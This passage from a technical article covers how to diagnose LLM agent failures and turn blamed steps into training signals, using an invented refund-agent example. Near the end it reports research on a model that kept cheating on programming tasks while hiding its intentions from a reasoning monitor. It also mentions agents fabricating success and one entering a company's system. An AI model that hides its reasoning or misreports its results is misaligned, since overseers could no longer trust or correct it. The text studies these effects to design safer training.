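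Retrying helps even without a diagnosis. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), counting a GAIA task as solved if any of three plain attempts succeeded raised the score by 10.9 points over a single attempt. Diagnosis should therefore be compared with other ways of retrying. Zhu, Ye and colleagues report in *AgentDebugX*, the successor to AgentDebug, that one rerun with their diagnosis repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks, while self-correction methods repaired 4 to 6. Diagnosis therefore seems to add some benefit beyond retrying, though 60 of the tasks still failed.

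*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that vague feedback gives the agent too little information to act on, while very specific feedback may not help with related failures. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), which analysed 257 unresolved first attempts, recommends giving the agent only limited guidance based on evidence from the run.

Feedback of this kind fixes the current customer's refund but doesn't change the agent for the next customer. To make the correction last, a developer has to build it into one of the six parts.

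### From errors to candidate changes

Each label in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) corresponds to a place to intervene. The table similarly links the kinds of error used here to changes in the system. Much of the table's evidence comes from experiments described earlier, few of which first sorted failures by kind, so a link shows only that a change is worth testing.

| Kind of error | Part | Candidate change | Evidence for the link |
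|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Request | Name the relevant files, limits or items | A list of files and interfaces raised Claude Opus 5 from 14% to 34% in *LoLBench* |
| Planning error | Prompt | State the decision rule and require the agent to apply it | Decisions that contradicted the model's own rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8% in the poker experiment |
| Planning error | Scaffold | Have a second model criticise the plan | Scores rose in all six comparisons in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, but the critic knew the grading criteria |
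| Misreading | Tools | Return clearer results | **Reasoning alone**; *SCOPE* shows that agents can ignore clear messages |
| Misreading | Context management | Remove outdated notes | Wrong moves fell from 31 to 10 of 75 cases in the file-locking task |
| Execution error | Tools | Offer a list of valid actions | Invalid web actions fell from 34% to 2%, but the agent sometimes picked arbitrarily |
| Execution error | Tools | Require a second identifier, such as the product name | **Reasoning alone** |
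| Execution error | Context management | Remove failed calls from the history | Indirect: adding them did harm in *The Cost of Failure* |
| Execution error | Weights | Train the model to reason before it answers | Qwen3's thinking models resisted their own earlier errors in the dictionary task |
| Invention | Tools | Supply what the agent wrongly assumed it had | Adding missing packages raised the InterCode solve rate from 68.6% to 78% |
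| Invention | Scaffold | Block an action until the run contains the evidence for it | **Reasoning alone** |
| Recovery error | Prompt | Add a section on checking the answer | AG2 gained about five points, though the prompt's layout changed too |
| Recovery error | Scaffold | Give feedback at the decisive step and continue from there | *AgentDebug* and its successor |
| Recovery error | Scaffold | Retry a busy service in code | **Reasoning alone** |
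| Violation | Prompt | State explicitly what is off limits | An operator's message stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from entering a real company's system in every rerun |
| Violation | Context management | Repeat the limit just before the action | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the message came three turns earlier |
| Any, if it persists | Weights | Train on the lesson | Training scored 10.3 points higher than putting the same reflections in context in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* |

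### A rule for choosing

The following rule is a synthesis of these results:

1. Estimate how often each cause recurs and how much harm it does. Huo and colleagues likewise advise ranking users' reports by frequency and business impact. Set aside failures that began outside the agent, which made up 14% to 26% of the AgentRx runs, and send them to whoever maintains the service or the task.
2. List the changes that might prevent the cause, and test the cheapest first on the same failures. Rerun the unchanged agent as well, as a control.
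3. Test any promising change on fresh tasks, and count the failures it introduces as well as those it prevents.
4. Consider training only if the error persists across several prompts and at least two scaffolds.

For a change that passes the second step, the quantity to estimate is

net benefit = (failures prevented − failures introduced) × cost of a failure − cost of the change

Suppose the lamp shop's agent handles 2,000 refund requests and refunds the wrong lamp in 100 of them. The shop labels these failures and finds that 40 are planning errors, the largest group. The 95% confidence interval for the planning share is about 31% to 50%.

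The shop considers three changes: a prompt that says to refund the damaged item, a clearer order record, and a `refund` tool that requires the product name and rejects a name that doesn't match the line number. It reruns all 100 requests with each change and once with no change. The figures are invented and show the number of correct refunds.

| Label | Failures | No change | New prompt | Clearer record | Stricter tool |
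|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 40 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Misreading | 25 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Execution error | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Invention | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Recovery error | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **22** | **32** | **30** | **52** |

The new prompt addresses the most common label and gains 10 refunds over the unchanged agent. The stricter tool gains 30 because it catches failures under three labels, although it does nothing for planning errors. It rejects a request to refund "blue lamp, line 2" whether the agent misread the record, typed the wrong digit or invented the lookup. If the agent deliberately chose the red lamp, it requests a refund for "red lamp, line 2", which the tool accepts.

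The shop should therefore compare how many failures each repair prevents, rather than how many failures carry each label. It can also use both repairs. The prompt costs almost nothing and helps with different failures than the tool does, so together they might produce 62 correct refunds if they don't interfere with each other.

The shop then tests 2,000 fresh requests with the old tool and another 2,000 with the stricter one. Wrong or missing refunds fall from 100 to 66. The 66 include 6 correct refunds that the stricter tool rejected because the customer's name for a lamp differed from the name in the record. The net reduction is 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.9. If each failure costs the shop €40, the stricter tool saves about €1,360 per 2,000 requests, which the shop can compare with the cost of building it.

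Planning errors remain with the new prompt, and 22 of the original 40 cases still fail. The shop can reword the rule, move it into the description of the `refund` tool, or run the same model in another scaffold. If the agent follows the rule in one of these versions, the model doesn't need retraining, and the shop can adopt that version. If the error persists in all of them, training is a reasonable option, provided the shop first checks that the rule is clear and that the agent receives enough information to apply it.

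## How can a blamed step be turned into a training signal?

To train on a blamed step, a developer can start a corrected demonstration there, use the step as the worse option in a comparison, penalize it, or take it as a reason to train the planner rather than the executor. These methods can replace or supplement the usual one, which gives the whole run a single reward.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. A common version for agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. *ProCAP* (2026) gives the credit or blame for run *i*, called its advantage, as

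A(*i*) = (R(*i*) − average R) / (standard deviation of R + δ)

R is the reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every word and action in the run gets the same advantage.

Suppose the lamp shop's agent attempts one refund four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each step of the successful run gets +1.73 and each step of the failed runs gets −0.58. In a failed run, the correct order lookup gets the same −0.58 as the wrong refund.

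This does less harm than it seems to. If all four runs begin with the same lookup, its one credit and three blames cancel out. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes the remaining problem as noise, because routine steps make the training signal more variable without adding information. The main harm is to good steps that happen to occur mostly in failed runs. If the agent double-checks the order in only one run and then refunds the wrong lamp, training discourages double-checking.

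The other weakness is that a group provides no training signal when all its runs have the same outcome, because every advantage is then zero. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every run in 66% of groups of eight. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in preliminary runs on ALFWorld, 59% to 64% of groups had identical outcomes.

### Imitating a repaired continuation

The first method replaces the blamed step *k*, lets the run continue to success, and trains the model to imitate what happened from that point. Training minimises

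L = −Σ log π(*a′*ₜ | *h*ₜ), summed over steps *t* = *k* to the end

Here π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the model chooses action *a* after history *h*, and *a′* is an action in the repaired run.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SCoRe, which corrects the blamed step and trains on the result. A small student model attempts a task. If it fails, a 72-billion-parameter teacher model finds the earliest wrong step and replaces it, and the student continues from there. The teacher can step in up to five times, and the run becomes training data only if the student eventually succeeds. SCoRe trains on the whole corrected run, including the sound steps before the error.

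Most of each run is therefore the student's own work, which matters because errors accumulate. A student trained only on a teacher's perfect runs has no training data from the situations its own mistakes create. If it errs on a fraction ε of steps, it can make up to εH(H − 1)/2 extra errors in a run of H steps. Under the paper's assumptions, correcting the student's own runs reduces this limit to εH. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limits are 1.9 and 0.2 extra errors.

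This method requires the blamed step to be no later than the real error. Otherwise, the error stays in the history and the model learns to continue from it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes this problem in mathematical reasoning, where a teacher's guidance after an incorrect step can reinforce the wrong path. Imitation suits planning errors best, because a new plan usually changes several later steps and the continuation includes all of them.

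SCoRe then adds reinforcement learning that starts just before the original error. If the student doesn't complete the task, it can receive a reward of 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a correctly formatted step that avoids the original error.

### Preferring the repaired action to the original

A second method shows the model two actions after the same history and trains it to prefer the one that worked. The usual technique is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

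L = −log σ( β [ log π(*a*⁺ | *h*)/π₀(*a*⁺ | *h*) − log π(*a*⁻ | *h*)/π₀(*a*⁻ | *h*) ] )

The repaired action is *a*⁺, the original is *a*⁻, and π₀ is the model before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π₀. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the original action to the repaired one. Earlier steps get neither credit nor blame, because both actions follow the same earlier steps.

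Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, built such pairs from an 8-billion-parameter agent's failed runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed five alternatives at each step and scored them and the original action from 0 to 1. A step became a candidate if the original scored below 0.45 and an alternative scored above 0.65. The agent then continued from the alternative, and the researchers kept the pair only if the agent completed the task.

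| Training data | Pairs | Score on 103 GAIA questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 35.9% |
| Scores, without replay | 4,126 | 43.6% |
| Replay, without scores | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Scores and replay | 671 | 49.5% |

Training on 671 pairs checked by replay improved the agent more than training on 4,126 unchecked pairs. The one-point gap between the last two rows is only about one question, so the scores mainly reduced the number of pairs needed. Training on whole runs, with successful ones preferred to failed ones, reached only 38.9%. When the team repeated whole-run training for several rounds, the agent's score on the easiest questions fell below its starting level, which the team attributes to the agent unlearning good steps in failed runs.

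The attribution has to name one step, and a replacement for that step must be available. Preference pairs suit execution errors and misreadings, where a single action or conclusion separates success from failure. In a sample that Li, Zeng and colleagues categorised by hand, 26.1% of the critical steps were errors in choosing or using tools, 25.1% were reasoning errors and 11.7% were errors in extracting information.

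*CausalFlow* also produces pairs of wrong and corrected steps. Bonagiri and colleagues propose using them for preference training but haven't yet trained a model on them. Their 555 repairs are nearly as many as the 671 pairs in the GAIA experiment, so there may be enough for training. The quality of the repairs is less certain, because the researchers confirmed only the 201 programming repairs by running the code.

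*CausalFlow* treats reasoning and tool calls as separate steps, so its preference for small edits could also produce bad training pairs. In the lamp log with the bad plan, the smallest repair changes `refund(7316, 2)` to `refund(7316, 1)` but leaves the reasoning for refunding line 2 in the history. A model trained on that pair would learn to act against its own reasoning. For a planning error, the pair should therefore contrast two plans, even if a one-digit edit would also make the run succeed.

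Preference training is possible without attribution. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes each step of an expert's run, samples a wrong action the student is likely to choose there, and trains the student to prefer the expert's action. It discards pairs that differ only in formatting or argument order, so the student learns about decisions rather than style.

### Rewarding or penalising single steps

The third method keeps reinforcement learning but gives different steps different advantages. GiGPO, for example, compares actions taken from the same state in several runs:

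advantage of a step = advantage of its run + ω × advantage over other actions from the same state

The weight ω controls how much the local comparison counts. The comparison needs no judge, but it works only where runs revisit the same states. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that it becomes unreliable when few runs share a state.

FAULT, the method in *My FAULT*, does use attribution. GPT-5.6 Sol first diagnoses a set of runs, giving each error a label, a step number and an exact quotation, which a check compares with the log. The agent learns to write such diagnoses of its own runs. FAULT then estimates a price for each kind of error from how strongly it goes with failure on the same task, and turns the prices into penalties:

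total penalty = λ × Σ (price of error kind × errors of that kind / steps in the run)

FAULT caps the sum at 1 and divides the total penalty among the blamed steps in proportion to their weights. Suppose a run of 10 steps contains a misreading with weight 1 and a needless call with weight 0.5, and λ is 0.4. The total penalty is 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.06, of which the misreading gets 0.04 and the needless call gets 0.02. Another limit keeps every successful run's score above that of every failed run.

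FAULT needs both the blamed step and the kind of error. It should work best for frequent errors that leave quotable evidence, such as misreadings and fabrications. An agent that never checks its result leaves no obvious evidence to quote.

Planning is generally harder to score step by step than execution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a system that uses code to check steps with verifiable results and a judge model to score planning and other steps that are hard to verify. The combination worked better than either kind of check alone. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) redistributes credit only within successful runs, because it is hard to tell which round of searching made a run fail.

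A score can also come from the model's own training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, define the Progress Advantage of an action as

β × log( probability after reinforcement learning / probability before )

The score is β times the natural log of the ratio between an action's probability after training and its probability before. It is 1.10β if training raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and −1.39β if training lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1. If the model has reached the best solution of its training problem, the score exactly equals the action's advantage. Computing the score requires only the two versions of the model, with no labelled steps.

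Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight runs. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 54.7% for a typical run to 62.1%, and Gemma4-4B's from 33.1% to 38.8%. On the hand-built teams in Who&When, blaming the lowest-scoring step was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, which is right only about a fifth of the time there.

The researchers didn't test the score as a training reward, and it might work poorly as one. It measures what earlier training already encouraged, so training on it again could strengthen bad behavior along with good. The score also depends on having the right earlier version of the model. In a box-pushing puzzle, choosing runs by score found a successful one every time when the researchers compared the model with its true starting point, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points when they used a related model instead.

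### Training the planner and the executor separately

If separate models plan and act, a developer can train one while holding the other fixed. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) does this in two stages, in outline:

```
stage 1:  freeze the planner
          for each task: get a plan, let the executor act,
                         reward the executor for a correct answer
stage 2:  freeze the executor
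          for each task: write a plan, let the executor act,
                         reward the planner
```

The planner's reward can take several forms. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) rewards a plan for how much it improves the executor's performance. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) trains only the planner and rewards it for making all the necessary tool calls, regardless of the final answer.

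This method uses at most a label for which component failed, and it can run without one. The label would help in the first stage, though. When the planner supplies a bad plan, an executor that follows it gets no reward and may learn to ignore plans. Leaving out runs labelled as planning errors would prevent this. In the second stage, the planner adapts to one particular executor, so its plans may work less well for a stronger one.

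Training the planner and executor separately addresses planning and execution errors most directly, but it can miss errors that arise between the two. *PilotRL* (2025) puts both roles in one model and also trains them to coordinate. It reports a temporary drop in the planner's reward, possibly because the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do. Developers can also handle each type of error differently without training. *R2D2* (Huang, Basu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a web agent's navigation and execution failures in different ways and stores the corrections in the agent's memory.

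### Comparisons with outcome-only training

Two of these studies directly compare their method with GRPO that rewards only the outcome. In the FAULT rows, both versions start from the same model, which has already learned to diagnose runs.

| Test | Model | Outcome-only GRPO | With step-level signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe: eight maths and fact-finding tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| SCoRe: four web research tests | Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 30.5 |
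| FAULT: ALFWorld success rate | Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 91.0 |
| FAULT: WebShop score | Qwen3-4B | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| FAULT: search questions | Qwen3-4B | 45.7 | 43.8 |

SCoRe's advantage depends on its reinforcement learning. Imitating corrected runs scored 46.1 on the first set of tests, better than imitating the teacher's own runs (43.0) but worse than outcome-only GRPO. Where each attempt starts seems to matter more than the extra rewards. Starting just before the error without the extra rewards scored 49.7. Keeping those rewards but starting every attempt from the beginning of the task scored 48.4, almost the same as GRPO.

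Most of FAULT's gain on ALFWorld came from parts of the method other than its penalties. Ordinary GRPO, starting from a model that had not learned to diagnose, reached 49.3%. Learning to diagnose raised this to 71.6%, and comparing actions from the same state raised it to 80.6%. The penalties account for at most the last 10.4 points. The WebShop comparison is uneven because FAULT trained on a score that gives credit for partly correct purchases and GRPO did not.

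Step-level signals may help most in long tasks. FAULT did worse than GRPO on the search questions, which take far fewer steps than ALFWorld's household tasks.

### What wrong attributions teach

In an example with invented figures, a judge blames one step in each of 100 failed runs and is right 40 times, about as often as AgentRx was on Who&When. In the other 60 runs, it blames a later symptom 30 times and a sound step 30 times. A model proposes a repair for each blamed step, and the developer replays each repair once.

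| Blamed step | Attributions | Repairs that succeed on replay | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive step | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| A later symptom | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| A sound step | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **40** |

Without replay, 60% of the training pairs target a step other than the original error. The symptom pairs train the agent to behave better after it has gone wrong, which may be useful but doesn't correct the original error. The pairs that blame sound steps do more harm because they make a good action less likely. For example, an agent might learn to avoid looking up the order.

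Discarding the repairs that fail raises the share of correct attributions from 40% to 70%. In general, if a share *p* of attributions is right, and replay passes a share *r* of the right ones and *q* of the wrong ones, the share after filtering is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 70%

Pairs that blame sound steps fall from 30% of the data to 7.5%. The three that remain come from repairs that succeeded by luck, and replaying the original action as a control would remove most of them. Pairs that blame symptoms fall only from 30% to 22.5%, because correcting a symptom can rescue the run.

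Filtering also changes which errors the agent learns from. Suppose the 40 correct attributions are split evenly between planning and execution errors, and that 50% of the planning repairs and 90% of the execution repairs pass when replayed. This gap is plausible because an agent may still fail to carry out a corrected plan. The developer would keep 10 planning pairs and 18 execution pairs, so the share of planning pairs would fall from 50% to 36%. The developer could restore the balance by replaying each planning repair several times or giving the kept planning pairs more weight.

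Filtering can even make training worse. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) trained a small agent on runs that a teacher took over partway through and completed. Keeping only the completions that passed a check reduced the agent's accuracy from 30.75% to 16.50%. Only 37.2% of the completions passed, and the rest included many of the difficult situations the agent needed to learn to recover from. Filtering also cut the training text by about three quarters, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to having less data.

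That seems to contradict the GAIA experiment, where replay improved the results, but the two methods use their data differently. A preference pair trains the model away from one action, so a wrong pair does direct harm. A teacher's unsuccessful completion may still contain many sensible steps to imitate. Strict filtering is therefore probably more valuable for preference training than for imitation.

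### Symptoms, recovery and hidden reasoning

Judges tend to blame symptoms because symptoms are easier to see. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In one of its examples, a wrong click at step 12 took a browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the later steps trying to get back. Scoring each step separately may put the blame on the last failed attempt. The paper's method passes suspicion from later steps back to the earlier ones they drew on.

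FAULT's penalties could have a similar bias, because they measure which errors accompany failure. In the command-line study, agents mostly fabricated success after they could no longer recover. Fabrication would therefore get a high penalty even though it rarely caused the failure. A developer may still want to penalise fabrication, but this probably wouldn't raise the success rate much.

Training only on clean runs creates a different problem, because the agent never practises recovering from a mistake. *PIVOT* (2026) notes that detailed guidance provides few examples of recovery when the student rarely succeeds. SCoRe's corrected runs have the same gap, since the teacher replaces each error before the student has to deal with its consequences. *EvoCUA* (2026) addresses this for computer-operating agents by creating one preference pair at the error, which favours the right action, and another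 just after it, which favours stopping to reflect and replan over blindly carrying on. The second pair directly trains against recovery errors.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. When the researchers included the second model's verdict in the reward and trained for long enough, the first model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

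FAULT is exposed to some of this risk. The text of its diagnoses receives no reward or penalty, so the agent can't directly increase its reward by reporting fewer errors. But the penalty for a blamed step applies to everything the agent wrote in that step, and the evidence may be a quotation from its reasoning. The agent could then lower its penalty by making a better decision or by writing nothing that the diagnosis can quote. *My FAULT* does not show that the agent learned to avoid writing quotable text.

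Hidden reasoning would also make errors much harder to diagnose, as in the lamp logs. It is safer to base penalties on actions and tool results, such as a call to refund a lamp that the order record shows is the wrong one. The reasoning should be left out of both the evidence and the penalty. This reduces the pressure on the reasoning but may not remove it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the actions.

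### Do outcome rewards make attribution unnecessary?

With enough attempts, outcome rewards can sort good steps from bad ones without a judge. Credit from successful runs balances the blame that a sound step gets in failed ones. Larger groups also reduce the number of attempts that provide no training signal. If groups had 64 attempts instead of eight, the agent that succeeds 5% of the time would fail every attempt in only 4% of them. An outcome test also can't pick out the wrong step to blame, because it scores only the run as a whole.

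Outcome rewards can also teach a student model things that a teacher can't. Lyu and colleagues set aside tasks that the student still failed after repeated corrections. After imitation training, the student solved 17.3% of the held-out maths tasks and 20.4% of the search tasks, and reinforcement learning raised these figures to 24.3% and 26.3%. Most of the 50 newly solved cases that the researchers read showed a better strategy, such as dividing the task differently or adding a check. Only 12% were best explained by the student correcting unstable output, such as a malformed call.

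*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B before and after outcome-only training on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, and DeepCoder-MT, a set of multi-turn programming tasks. They could measure the quality of single steps in both.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
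| States where the trained model chose the better step | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from an inserted error, before → after training | 38.6% → 51.3% | 22.9% → 38.5% |

Outcome-only training made the model much better at recovering from mistakes, but no better and perhaps slightly worse at choosing ordinary steps. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared when it had few turns, because recovery takes time.

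This is the strongest argument for step-level training. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong customer may have no chance to correct it, so the ability to recover from mistakes is of little use. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues also found that step-level signals helped only when they were accurate. On FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, these signals largely removed the weakness under tight turn limits. On a tool-calling benchmark without exact values, two methods with denser signals did about as well as GRPO. Their own method, BudgetMix RL, varies the number of turns allowed during training instead of using attribution. This improved performance across turn limits and reduced the decline in single-step performance.

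The choice therefore depends largely on how much each attempt costs and how accurately blame is assigned. If the shop can simulate thousands of refunds and check the results automatically, outcome rewards are a sensible default, with a limit on turns so that the agent can't rely on recovering from its mistakes. If attempts are expensive or mistakes are irreversible, a few hundred replay-checked pairs may be more useful. The training comparisons above used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether outcome rewards would close the gap in much larger models with far more attempts.
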